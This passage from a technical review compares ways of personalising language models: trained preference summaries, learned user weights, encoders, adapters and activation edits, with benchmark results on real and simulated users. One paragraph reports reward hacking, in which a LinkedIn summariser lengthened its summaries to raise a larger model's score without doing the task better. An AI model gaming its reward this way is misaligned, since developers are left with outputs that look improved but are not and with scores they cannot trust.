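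On ELIX and Roleplay, a summary from an untrained writer was no better than no summary, or was worse. This supports training the writer, at least when it is a 3-billion-parameter model.

POPI's improvement came from what its summaries contained, not from their brevity. The summaries became shorter during training, although the loss includes no penalty for length, and short summaries are easier for a small generator to follow. To test whether brevity explained the gain, Chen and colleagues instructed the untrained model to write short summaries in the same format on ELIX. These averaged 79 tokens and won 47.5% of comparisons, almost the same as the untrained model's long summaries, while POPI's won 63.8%.

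The trained summaries reuse a small set of phrases. The summaries for a child and a preteen both recommend "child-centric language and simple definitions", and those for a college student and an expert both recommend "technical accuracy and technical jargon". They work almost like labels for the five levels, which is all ELIX requires. They also affect the generator in odd ways. For example, the child's summary mentions a young child's grammar and sentence structure, and the generator's explanation of a thermostat sounds as if a child were giving it.

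The tenfold compression on ELIX is less dependable than the gain in quality. With other reasonable values of β or the KL penalty weight, the average length ranged from 119 to 198 tokens, while accuracy changed by only about three percentage points. Every result comes from one training run, so the length could also vary from run to run. On the part of AlignX where the signals are short demographic descriptions, training lengthened the summaries from 138 to 188 tokens.

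Arora and colleagues saw much stronger growth in length when they trained a similar model at LinkedIn. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model summarises a member's profile and job searches, and a larger frozen model uses the summary to predict which jobs the member will apply for. With no constraint on length, the summaries grew so quickly that the team stopped the run early. Longer summaries were more likely to include something that improved the larger model's score. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits flaws in the reward without doing the intended task better. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed the growth, and a length penalty held the summaries at about 150 tokens. Rewarding useful predictions therefore does not reliably keep summaries short, and a developer who needs short ones should include a length penalty.

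POPI did least well on Roleplay. Training raised the win rate there by 16 points over untrained summaries, but accuracy at identifying the preferred answer rose only from 53.3% to 54.8%. The trained summary for a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability reads "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics", then lists other things an assistant can do. Chen and colleagues explain that when the reward is weak, the KL penalty pulls the summary-writing model back towards its default chatbot behaviour. A summary like this contains nothing about the user, so some of the improvement on Roleplay may come from removing misleading text. The experiments did not include a control that gave each user somebody else's summary, which would have shown how much of the gain came from personalisation.

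POPI rewards only the outcome, so the model that writes the description is rewarded for accuracy only when it improves predictions. *P-GenRM* (2026) adds a direct reward. It trains a reward model to infer the user's preferences before judging an answer, and scores both the reasoning and the judgement. The scoring uses explicit preference criteria, which are available only during training and which developers rarely have for real users.

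*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) compares its summary writer with a version trained without reinforcement learning. When both read the user's full history, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.0% on AlignX and from 51.2% to 58.1% on PersonaMem. On the other six tests, the effect ranged from a loss of under 1 point to a gain of 3.5 points.

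### A summary for each question

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of POPI that reads each question and writes a new summary for it. With the generator frozen, this raised the win rate on ELIX from 63.8% to 66.4%, a difference well within the margin of error, and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 71%. The summaries were twice as long.

The researchers conclude that stable preferences provide most of the benefit. ELIX could hardly have shown otherwise, because each of its users has one level of education and wants every topic explained at that level. Testing that claim would require users whose preferences vary by topic.

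### Training the writer with a reward model

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, had published a similar method, PLUS, three months before POPI. PLUS stands for Preference Learning Using Summarization. Its reader is a reward model instead of a generator. The loss is the Bradley-Terry formula with the summary added:

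loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c, z) − r(x, y_r, z) ),

where r(x, y, z) is the score of answer y for a user with summary z. The reward model learns by ordinary gradients. The summariser receives the negative of the loss as a reward when it finishes a summary.

In each round, the summariser writes summaries for a batch of users and updates its weights according to the rewards, then the reward model updates its weights on the same summaries. The same summary can therefore earn a different reward in a later round. Nam and colleagues chose proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, because it works well with changing rewards. Like GRPO, PPO clips its updates, but it trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing a summary with others for the same user.

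PLUS first tests its method on simulated users who each supplied two to four past choices. In UltraFeedback-P2, the task is to find out whether a user cares more about helpfulness or honesty and then apply this to answers on new subjects. In UltraFeedback-P4, users care about some combination of four qualities. The table shows pairwise accuracy with a summariser and a reward model of 3 billion parameters each.

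| What the reward model reads about the user | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Summary by the untrained 3B model | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Summary by GPT-4o | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Summary by PLUS | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| The user's true preferences | 69.0% | 73.1% |

On P2, the trained model's summaries were as useful as the users' true preferences, while those by GPT-4o, a far larger model, were no better than those by the small model without training. This is some of the best evidence that general ability is not enough to write good descriptions, and that a model has to learn which differences between users matter. On P4, however, PLUS led GPT-4o by less than two points and remained far below the result with true preferences. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might infer more from the same choices.

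In a simpler test, half of the users liked hearing about cats and half about dogs. The untrained model sometimes wrote instead that a user preferred short, factual information, a feature of the examples unrelated to the animal. The trained model wrote that the user was interested in cats. When new users chose between birds and rabbits, PLUS was still right 93.7% of the time, against 85.8% for untrained summaries. With only three training runs and wide margins of error, that gap could be due to chance.

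PLUS lost little accuracy when the researchers gave the summariser only the answers that users had chosen, without the rejected ones. With the smaller reward model, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.3% on P2 and rose slightly on P4. This is convenient for developers, since most assistants give one answer at a time and so collect no rejected ones.

PLUS credits its gains to training the two models together, whereas POPI found that joint training ruined its summaries for other generators. The two findings can be reconciled. When PLUS froze the reward model and trained only the summariser, accuracy on P2 was between 42% and 53%, which suggests that the frozen reward model had never learned to score answers usefully. POPI's frozen reader is already a working language model, so its probabilities respond sensibly to a summary from the start. PLUS also instructs the summariser to stay under 50 words,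 or 100 for real users, which may have prevented the runaway growth in summary length seen in POPI's alternating experiment.

### What a new user needs

POPI and PLUS both require training, but only for the models that users share. Once the writer is trained, a new user such as Ruth needs no gradient steps, vector or adapter. If the developer skips POPI's second stage, the generator is also plug-and-play, but the writer still needs training.

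The need for training data is harder to meet than the need for computing. POPI's main experiments used 20,000 users per dataset, all simulated, whereas SynthesizeMe tuned its instruction on data from a few hundred real people. PRISM is one of the few collections that record many choices by identifiable people, and Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on data from 1,000 of its users.

On new conversations with those same 1,000 people, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 61.3% for summaries from an untrained writer and 59.8% for a reward model that had no information about the user. With about 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The order reversed on 308 people absent from the training data, where PLUS scored 59.7%, the untrained writer's summaries 62.3% and the reward model without user information 62.9%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to having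 too little data for such varied users. The trained writer therefore did not help with new users, whom a shared writer is supposed to serve without further training.

The better-known result from PLUS seems to contradict this, but it relies on another reward model's scores rather than the users' own choices. GPT-4o answered questions from the same 308 people with and without their PLUS summaries, and the reward model scored the personalised answers higher in 72% of comparisons. Its scores took into account how important each person had said qualities such as factuality and safety were to them. A reward model given the same information correctly predicted only 62.3% of new users' actual choices, so the scores are a weak guide to which answers the 308 people would have preferred. The scoring may also have favoured answers that mention the user's values, as when GPT-4o began a conclusion by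 referring to "the importance you place on safety".

Many of the PRISM summaries are still generic. In one, the user's preferences "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which is close to what the untrained Llama wrote about the college student. Such advice could improve the answers many people get without being personal. When GPT-4o predicted which of two existing answers a new user had chosen, the summaries raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. The later GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% without any information about the user, and the summaries did not change its score.

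## Representing the user as learned numbers

POPI and PLUS train a model to describe a user's preferences in words. Other researchers instead represent the user as numbers, which a system either fits to the user's choices or computes from them.

### Why use numbers?

A description can record only what its writer can put into words. Ruth may reliably prefer answers with a certain rhythm or warmth without being able to describe it, and a language model that reads her choices may not be able to describe it either. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are often hard to articulate, so a system should learn them from behaviour. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) objects to designers deciding in advance which qualities matter, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because people's tastes are more complex than any such list.

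Numbers can also record preferences more finely than a description such as "prefers fairly short answers", which doesn't specify how short. A weight on brevity can be 0.62 or 0.71, and that difference can determine which of two similar answers is chosen. Numbers take up little or no space in the prompt, too.

Perhaps the strongest argument concerns scarce data. Suppose that 1,000 users each had an opinion of 10,000 answers. A table of those opinions would have 10 million entries, far too many to estimate from a few choices per person. Collaborative ranking, a method from recommender systems, assumes that every user's row is a mixture of the same B basic rows:

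P = WR.

P is the full table, R contains the basic rows and W contains each user's B weights. With B = 10, there are 110,000 numbers to estimate instead of 10 million, and only ten of them are specific to Ruth. Everyone else's choices help to estimate R, so Ruth's are needed only to estimate her own weights. Statisticians call this sharing statistical strength. A trained description writer such as POPI's also learns from many users, but an untrained one relies on whatever information about people its language model already contains.

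### A few weights on shared tastes

LoRe applies this idea to language models. Since there is no end to the possible answers, it replaces the basic rows with B reward functions that can score any answer y to a prompt x. User i's reward is

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. PersonalLLM's simulated users have the same formula, but LoRe has to learn both the functions and the weights. In the experiments, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and each basic function is a learned weighted sum of them.

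Training fits the functions and the training users' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and minimises the same loss over only that user's weights, which are a handful of numbers.

LoRe predicted 93% to 96% of the choices made by new simulated users in PersonalLLM after nine examples from each, compared with 86% to 93% for one Bradley-Terry model shared by all users. The test suits LoRe unusually well because the users were generated with the same formula that LoRe uses. The choices were also easy to predict, since each was between a user's favourite answer and their least favourite.

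The results for real people are harder to interpret. On PRISM, new users supplied about four examples each, and LoRe scored 71.0% against 61.0% for the shared model. Ten points is a surprisingly large gain from four examples, and some of it may come from better shared functions rather than personal weights. Results on a collection of Reddit summaries support this suspicion. LoRe led the shared model by 6.2 points when the training users had supplied 100 choices each, but by only 2.4 when they had supplied 150, though new users supplied 50 choices each in both cases.

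PAL expresses a similar idea geometrically. It builds on the ideal point model from psychology, in which a person prefers whichever option lies closer to an ideal. User i's ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes that all users share:

a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K.

Again, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The probability that the user prefers y_1 to y_2 rises with

‖f(x, y_2) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(x, y_1) − f(a_i)‖²,

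where f is a small network that maps text embeddings into a space in which distance should reflect human judgements. Training fits f and the prototypes once, and a new user needs only an optimisation over K weights. Until Ruth has made some choices, the system can give her the average weights of earlier users.

In a second version of PAL, each prototype is a function of the prompt, so one prototype can represent people who want short answers about code and long ones about history. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula, because it scores answers by an inner product instead of a distance. Ryan and colleagues compared PAL with SynthesizeMe, but they combined fixed prototypes with an inner product, so their results apply to a variant of the original.

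In simulations with a known number of user types, PAL's accuracy approached 100% once it had that many prototypes. With more prototypes, though, each new user had to supply more comparisons. On the Reddit summaries, however, extra prototypes made almost no difference, even for users whose own weights PAL had learned. It scored 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

Chen, Rege and colleagues blame the data, because the people who collected it gave workers strict criteria and kept the workers who agreed with the researchers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with an analysis of the five most active workers in the same dataset. The majority's verdict matched 81% to 87% of each worker's choices, which leaves little for personalisation to add.

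### Ruth's numbers after each choice

Suppose a system recognises two prototypes, brief and thorough, and gives each a weight of 0.5, meaning that Ruth is equally likely to be either. A brief user picks the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and a thorough user does so 20% of the time. After each choice Ruth makes, the system updates the weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that a user of that type would have made the same choice, then rescaling them to add up to 1.

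| Ruth's choice | Brief | Thorough | Chance that she picks the shorter answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Short answer about heat pumps | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% |
| Paragraphs over bullets about bread, equal length | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% |
| Shorter answer about boilers | 0.94 | 0.06 | 76% |
| Longer answer about Roman history | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% |

The bread choice doesn't change Ruth's weights, because neither prototype includes a preference about bullets. Her weights would stay the same even if she rejected a hundred bulleted answers in favour of others of equal length.

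A third prototype could represent someone who picks paragraphs over bullets 80% of the time and ignores length. Starting from equal weights, the heat-pump choice gives 0.44 to brief, 0.11 to thorough and 0.44 to paragraphs, since the long answer was also the bulleted one. The bread choice then moves the weights to 0.35, 0.09 and 0.56. This is an advantage in preference attribution because the weights retain both explanations of the first choice, in proportion to the evidence, whereas "prefers short answers" records only one.

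The advantage depends on having the third prototype. PAL and LoRe have to learn it from other users' choices, so the fixed set may lack a taste that few of those users share, and Ruth cannot add it, however many choices she makes. A written description can include an unusual taste as soon as somebody notices it.

PAL and LoRe also interpret and calculate the weights differently. In the table, 0.8 is the probability that Ruth is a brief user, so with enough evidence it should approach 0 or 1. In PAL and LoRe, 0.8 means that her taste is a mixture, four parts brief to one part thorough. Both methods use the best-fitting weights instead of applying Bayes' rule, which can lead to overconfidence. After a single choice, LoRe's loss is lowest when all the weight is on the function that most favours the chosen answer, so the heat-pump pair alone could lead it to classify Ruth's taste as entirely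 brief. Stopping the optimisation early or penalising extreme weights would limit this.

### One pass over the user's choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the Bayesian calculation. It replaces the prototypes with a hidden vector z that can take any value. An exact update over every possible vector is intractable, so VPL trains an encoder, q, to approximate it. The encoder takes several of a user's preference pairs and outputs a normal distribution over z. A reward model then scores answers for a given z, much as PLUS's does for a given summary, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability that the user prefers one answer to another.

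Training maximises

E_{z∼q} [ log P(choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | the user's pairs) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is high when vectors drawn from q predict the user's choices well. The second term penalises differences between q and p(z), a distribution that is the same for every user. The encoder therefore learns to give a user a distribution different from p(z) only where that improves prediction.

Developers train the encoder and the reward model once. For a new user, VPL needs one forward pass of the encoder over a few pairs, with no optimisation.

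The spread of the distribution indicates how uncertain the system is, which can help it choose what to ask. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues selected the comparisons that would reveal the most about z and reached the same performance with half as many comparisons. They suggest that a language assistant could do the same. For Ruth, a useful comparison would be between a short bulleted answer and a long one in paragraphs.

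VPL's main language test used simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and PLUS later used a version of the same test. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. The ordinary model scored so low because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the two types of user agreed. VPL remained ahead when the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the choices given to the encoder, which is slightly more noise than the first section's estimate for real people.

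A more serious limitation is that the encoder's examples came from a small pool, only 16 questions for the larger of the two models tested. The encoder may have learned to interpret answers to those particular questions, whereas Ruth's choices come from whatever she asks. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to extend VPL to preferences from natural conversation. The encoder's speed may also limit how much VPL gains from extra examples. When Bose and colleagues gave the methods more examples per new user, VPL's vectors and accuracy changed little, while LoRe improved steadily. Optimisation can keep adjusting Ruth's weights to fit her choices, but VPL's encoder produces its vector once and doesn't check it against them.

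Group preference optimization (GPO), which Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced, also needs only a forward pass. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, e_i, and each comes with a score, s_i, for how much a user or group likes it. A separate transformer (the type of network behind most language models) reads m scored examples and predicts the scores of the others. Training maximises

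Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p( s_i | e_1, …, e_n, s_1, …, s_m ),

averaged over many groups and over different values of m. The transformer ignores the order of the examples and learns once how to generalise from a few of them. GPO computes no lasting vector for Ruth. It keeps her embedded examples and reads them again for every prediction, so it resembles showing the model her past choices, except that each one takes up a single position instead of hundreds of tokens.

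Group preference optimization (GPO) also works for individuals. Zhao, Dang and Grover took 100 people from each of 15 American opinion surveys and gave the transformer 12 of each person's answers. GPO predicted that person's answers to 18 other questions better than prompting or a language model fine-tuned to learn from examples. The questions were multiple-choice, on topics such as guns, and the researchers leave longer answers to future work.

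### Getting the numbers into the generator

LoRe, PAL, VPL and GPO score answers, but a language model still has to write them. The simplest approach is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. A developer can also train a language model on the scores. For LoRe, Bose and colleagues propose training one language model for each basic reward function and combining the models according to the user's weights.

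Persona-Plug feeds the numbers to the generator directly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, argue that retrieval shows the model a few relevant items but misses a user's overall style. Their system encodes every item in the history as a vector h_j and the current request as a vector x, then calculates

α_j = exp(x · h_j) / Σ_k exp(x · h_k)

P_u = Σ_j α_j Proj(h_j).

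The weight α_j is larger for items that resemble the request, but every item contributes. Proj is a small network that converts the result into the same form as the generator's word vectors. The system puts the vector P_u and a learned instruction vector, which is the same for all users, in front of the request.

Training adjusts the request encoder, Proj and the instruction vector, while the history encoder and the generator stay frozen. A new user needs only a forward pass, although the system must compute a new P_u for each request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call this plug-and-play because the generator does not change. However, a developer who can only send text through an API cannot insert P_u.

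On LaMP's film-tagging task, Persona-Plug reached 55.9% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for the best retrieval method. On paper titles, its ROUGE-1 score was only slightly higher, at 0.487 against 0.483. Part of the gain on film tags may come from learning the task from many users' tags, which also seems to have helped the small model that Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned.

The largest numerical representation is an adapter for each user. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) calls its version One PEFT Per User (OPPU), where PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It first trains a shared adapter for the task on everybody's data. It then freezes the result and trains another adapter on one user's history. *PLUME* (2026) describes how the parts combine. For each weight matrix that the method adapts,

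W_u = W_0 + BA + B_u A_u,

where W_0 belongs to the original model, BA is the shared adapter and B_u A_u is Ruth's. The factors are long and thin, and their shorter side is called the rank. If W_0 has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536. A model has many such matrices, so Ruth's adapter may still contain millions of numbers, and computing it means fine-tuning on her data.

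That capacity is useful only with enough data. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning for each user raised accuracy on LaMP's citation task from 50.2% to 50.6%. But Dong and colleagues found that a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and that adding a user embedding to one shared model improved on it by at most 6%. Their three datasets had only five to eight users each and between 53,000 and 333,000 samples. Ruth has made only ten choices, so her case is closer to the LaMP test.

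*PLUME* reports that OPPU's performance drops sharply at low ranks, so shrinking the adapters is not a simple remedy. *PLUME* instead makes small adjustments for each user within a space that all users share. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another method, Per-Pcs, which lets users assemble an adapter from pieces of other people's adapters. Both methods bring adapters closer to the approach of PAL and LoRe.

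"Learned parameters" can therefore mean very different things for a new user:

| Method | Learned once, for everyone | Computed for a new user | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Basic reward functions | A few weights | Small optimisation |
| PAL | Mapping and prototypes | A few weights | Small optimisation |
| VPL | Encoder and reward model | A distribution over one vector | Forward pass |
| GPO | Preference transformer | Embeddings of the user's examples | Forward pass |
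| Persona-Plug | Request encoder, Proj, instruction vector | One vector per request | Forward pass |
| OPPU | Task adapter | A whole adapter | Fine-tuning |

An objection to one of these methods may not apply to the others. Fine-tuning for every user is a heavy burden for OPPU, for example, but not for VPL. A later section compares how much storage the methods need and how hard they are to move between models. The methods can also be combined with text, as in the versions of OPPU that use the adapter with retrieved items or a written profile.

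### Can anyone read the numbers?

The usual objection to learned numbers is that they are opaque, so Ruth could not correct them as she could a written description.

Supporters reply that the structure can be meaningful even if nobody named its parts in advance. Chen, Rege and colleagues describe PAL as interpretable because each user is a mixture of a few prototypes. A developer could label each prototype by looking at the answers closest to it, and Ruth could then adjust "80% brief" with a slider. When Poddar and colleagues plotted VPL's vectors, the two types of simulated user formed separate clusters. Supporters can add that a distribution over z includes a measure of uncertainty, which a written description usually lacks.

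These replies are most convincing where the researchers already knew which types of user existed. The clusters were easy to recognise because the researchers had created only two types of user. Real users might form no clear clusters, or clusters that nobody can name.

The weights may not have a fixed meaning. Suppose every LoRe user's weight on "brief" lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The system could replace its two reward functions with milder ones that match the tastes of users at 0.3 and 0.7, then stretch everyone's weights to run from 0 to 1. Its predictions would stay the same, but a user at 0.6 would move to 0.75. Users' choices alone therefore cannot determine which set of numbers is right. A label such as "brief" describes one of several possible solutions, and training the system again could produce another.

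### Turning a description into edits or weights

Some methods start with a written description and convert it into numbers. Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, Chameleon, in *Personalize Your LLM*. A language model reads a selection of the user's history and writes two descriptions, one of the user and one of a neutral assistant. Ruth's description might mention quick explanations in everyday words. The model then answers questions in line with each description, producing synthetic pairs of personal and neutral answers.

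The program uses these pairs to find two directions in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. One direction, θ_P, captures what the personal answers have in common. The other, θ_N, comes from the boundary that best separates the neutral answers from the personal ones. While the model writes to Ruth, the program edits the activations x in selected layers:

x ← x + [ (x · θ_P) / (θ_P · θ_P) ] θ_P

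x ← x − [ (x · θ_N) / (θ_N · θ_N) ] θ_N.

The first edit doubles the part of x that lies along θ_P, and the second removes the part along θ_N. If the directions are at right angles and x has components of 3 and 2 along them, the result has components of 6 and 0. But a component of −3 along θ_P would become −6, so the formula moves an activation that points away from Ruth's style even further away. Chameleon changes no weights and needs little data, but it needs access to the model's internal workings.

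On LaMP's film-tagging task, Chameleon raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 19.8% to 39.6%. Zhang, Adila and colleagues also computed one pair of directions from 100 users and applied it to people with no history. Accuracy was still 36.3%, about five-sixths of the original improvement. Accuracy also rose as they pooled more users, up to 100, instead of finding separate directions for each person. They rightly present this as an advantage for new users, but it also suggests that the edits mainly help the model with the task rather than tailor it to each person.

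The 2025 paper *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a user's profile into an adapter. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, and the system can then generate Ruth's adapter with a forward pass instead of fine-tuning. If her profile is wrong about why she chose the short heat-pump answer, the adapter can reproduce the mistake, but she could still find and correct it in the text and have the system regenerate the adapter.

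## Which representation predicts a user's choices best

A written description, a set of past choices and a vector can all represent the same user. One way to compare them is to derive each from the same few choices made by real people and see which best predicts those people's later choices. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench for this purpose.

### Real users and hard choices

PersonalRewardBench combines votes from Chatbot Arena with ratings from PRISM. Each PRISM participant held five or six conversations and rated answers from 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs of PRISM answers that differed in quality by less than 10%.

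They then applied three filters. The first kept only users with at least five pairs, which excluded more than 10,000 Arena visitors. The second used GPT-4o-mini to keep only questions that reasonable people might disagree about how to answer. A request to explain gravity to a five-year-old passes this test, but "What is 2 + 2?" does not. The third dropped pairs on which five language models all agreed after judging each pair in both orders. This left 131 Arena users with 1,338 pairs and 723 PRISM users with 16,705 pairs.

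The third filter makes the benchmark much harder than ordinary use because it removes most pairs in which one answer is plainly better. A judge with no information about the user would usually have got those pairs right, so a judge with 55% accuracy here could be much more accurate on everyday questions.

The filter may also disadvantage the five models used in it, because it was more likely to keep pairs they misjudged. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the main experiments, was one of the five. Its inclusion could partly explain why it predicted only 56.7% of Arena choices without user information, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which was not included, predicted 61.4%.

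### What the persona added

The table shows pairwise accuracy for prompted judges, with 95% confidence intervals. The test covers 89 Arena users and 378 PRISM users. The running memory imitates ChatGPT's memory feature. A model writes one to five observations about the user after each past conversation, and the judge reads the whole list. The last two rows use the persona-writing instruction that Ryan and colleagues tuned on the 70B model.

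| What the judge reads about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 1.2 |
| Running memory | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 57.6 ± 4.1 | 54.2 ± 1.2 | 54.2 ± 1.2 |
| Persona | 57.4 ± 4.1 | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 53.7 ± 1.2 | 53.8 ± 1.3 |
| Demonstrations | 55.1 ± 4.1 | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 54.9 ± 1.2 | 57.8 ± 1.3 |
| Persona and demonstrations | 57.9 ± 4.1 | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 53.3 ± 1.2 | 57.0 ± 1.3 |
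| Persona, 70B instruction | 59.2 ± 4.1 | – | 55.0 ± 1.2 | – |
| Persona and demonstrations, 70B instruction | 61.6 ± 4.0 | – | 55.2 ± 1.3 | – |

With the 70B model, demonstrations alone raised accuracy on Arena by 5.3 points, and adding the persona to them made no difference. The persona alone did slightly worse than no information. The pattern on PRISM was the same.

The persona was more useful to the 8B model. With the better instruction, the persona alone raised Arena accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 1.4 for demonstrations alone, and the two together raised it by 7.9. A small model may gain more from a written conclusion because it has trouble drawing one from raw choices, as the PersonalLLM experiments also suggested. However, the running memory, whose notes are never checked against the user's choices, came within about a point of the best persona on both datasets. The 8B results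 therefore support giving a small judge written notes more than they support SynthesizeMe's way of producing them.

The Arena results are also less certain than the intervals suggest. Every published Arena percentage is consistent with a test of 284 pairs, with the prompted judges scored on each pair in both orders, for a total of 568 judgements. Two judgements of the same pair are not independent. If the intervals treat them as independent, the true margins of error are closer to 6 points than 4.

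*SynthesizeMe* claims an improvement of 4.4 points on Arena in its abstract, which is the full method's lead over the running memory with the 70B model (62.0% against 57.6%). The intervals overlap, but both methods judged the same pairs, and a paired test might still show a difference. However, demonstrations alone also scored 62.0%, so the 4.4 points are not evidence that the persona helps. The paper's 3.4-point improvement on PRISM is the lead of demonstrations without a persona over no personalisation.

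Ryan and colleagues also tested SynthesizeMe with seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 68.1% of choices there with no user information and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe. The researchers suggest that Google may have tuned it on the public Arena data, in which case its predictions would already reflect what Arena visitors tend to like.

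### Learned numbers, demographics and the average user

Ryan and colleagues compared their prompts with three methods that represent the user numerically. They also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which is not given any information about who is choosing. The table shows results for the full SynthesizeMe method, using the 70B model's instruction for the two smaller models.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
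|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, prompted judge | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | – | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | – | 56.8% | 54.2% | – |
| Unpersonalised reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| The same with personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

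SynthesizeMe beats the numerical methods on Arena with the two larger models. On PRISM, VPL beats SynthesizeMe by six points at 3B and three at 8B. The amount of training data probably explains much of this difference. VPL, PAL and GPO have to learn from other users how tastes vary, and PersonalRewardBench has 280 training users for PRISM but only 23 for Arena. SynthesizeMe relies on what its language model already contains, which helps more when the model is large. The researchers gave PAL only two prototypes, and hardware limits kept them from running VPL and PAL at 70B.

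Ryan and colleagues also gave a judge the demographic details that PRISM records for its participants. They conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. This holds with the 70B model, which scored 53.9% with demographics, slightly below its score with no information. The 3B model, however, scored 55.0% with demographics and no more than 52.2% with any version of SynthesizeMe.

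The unpersonalised reward model predicted choices better than every prompt and every numerical method. It was trained on thousands of choices from the same two platforms, including earlier choices by the test users, though the data didn't identify them. Adding personas to the input of the 70B version raised its Arena score from 71.5% to 72.2%, or two more correct predictions out of 284. A developer with that much data from the right population would therefore gain more from training a model on the population's average taste than from describing each user to an untrained judge.

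### Training a judge to use the description

*P-GenRM* repeats these tests and adds a judge trained to infer a persona and scoring criteria for each question before comparing the answers. The table shows results with 8B models. Standard errors are about 2 points on Arena and 0.5 to 0.9 on PRISM. Doubling them gives margins roughly comparable to the 95% intervals above.

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
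|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge, past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Prompted judge, SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Unpersonalised reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Trained judge | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Trained judge, similar users' preferences only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Trained judge, 24 scores averaged | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The trained judge beat the unpersonalised reward model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. At 70B, the margins were 2.3 and 2.8. These results are better evidence for descriptions than anything in the original tests, but the trained judge also writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, which could improve its predictions even without user information. *P-GenRM* does not include a judge that received the same training without user information.

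Another comparison nearly fills this gap. When the judge scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell by 5.8 points on Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. Other people's preferences can lower a judge's accuracy, so the drop may overstate how much the user's own preferences help compared with having none. But the drop would be hard to explain if the judge did not use the user's own preferences at all.

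The best results came from averaging 16 scores based on the user's own preferences and eight based on similar users' preferences. The Arena score was 75.9%, not far below the first section's rough estimate of how consistently people choose (80%).

*P-GenRM* also tested its method as a prompt, without training. In all eight comparisons, across four models, a persona inferred for each question predicted choices better than SynthesizeMe's fixed persona. The largest gap was on PRISM with OpenAI's o3, where the scores were 63.9% and 58.5%. The method can also use preferences that users state outright, which PRISM records, and this may explain part of that gap. The result is still evidence against POPI's assumption that one stable summary is enough.

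A preliminary test on 15% of PRISM compared how well o3 predicted users' choices when given different information about them. It predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices, and 64.2% with the user's own instructions for how the AI should behave. Combining the persona, those instructions and the user's ratings of what mattered to them raised this to 66.2%, so the sources seem to complement each other, although differences this small could be due to chance.

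### When the model has to write the answer

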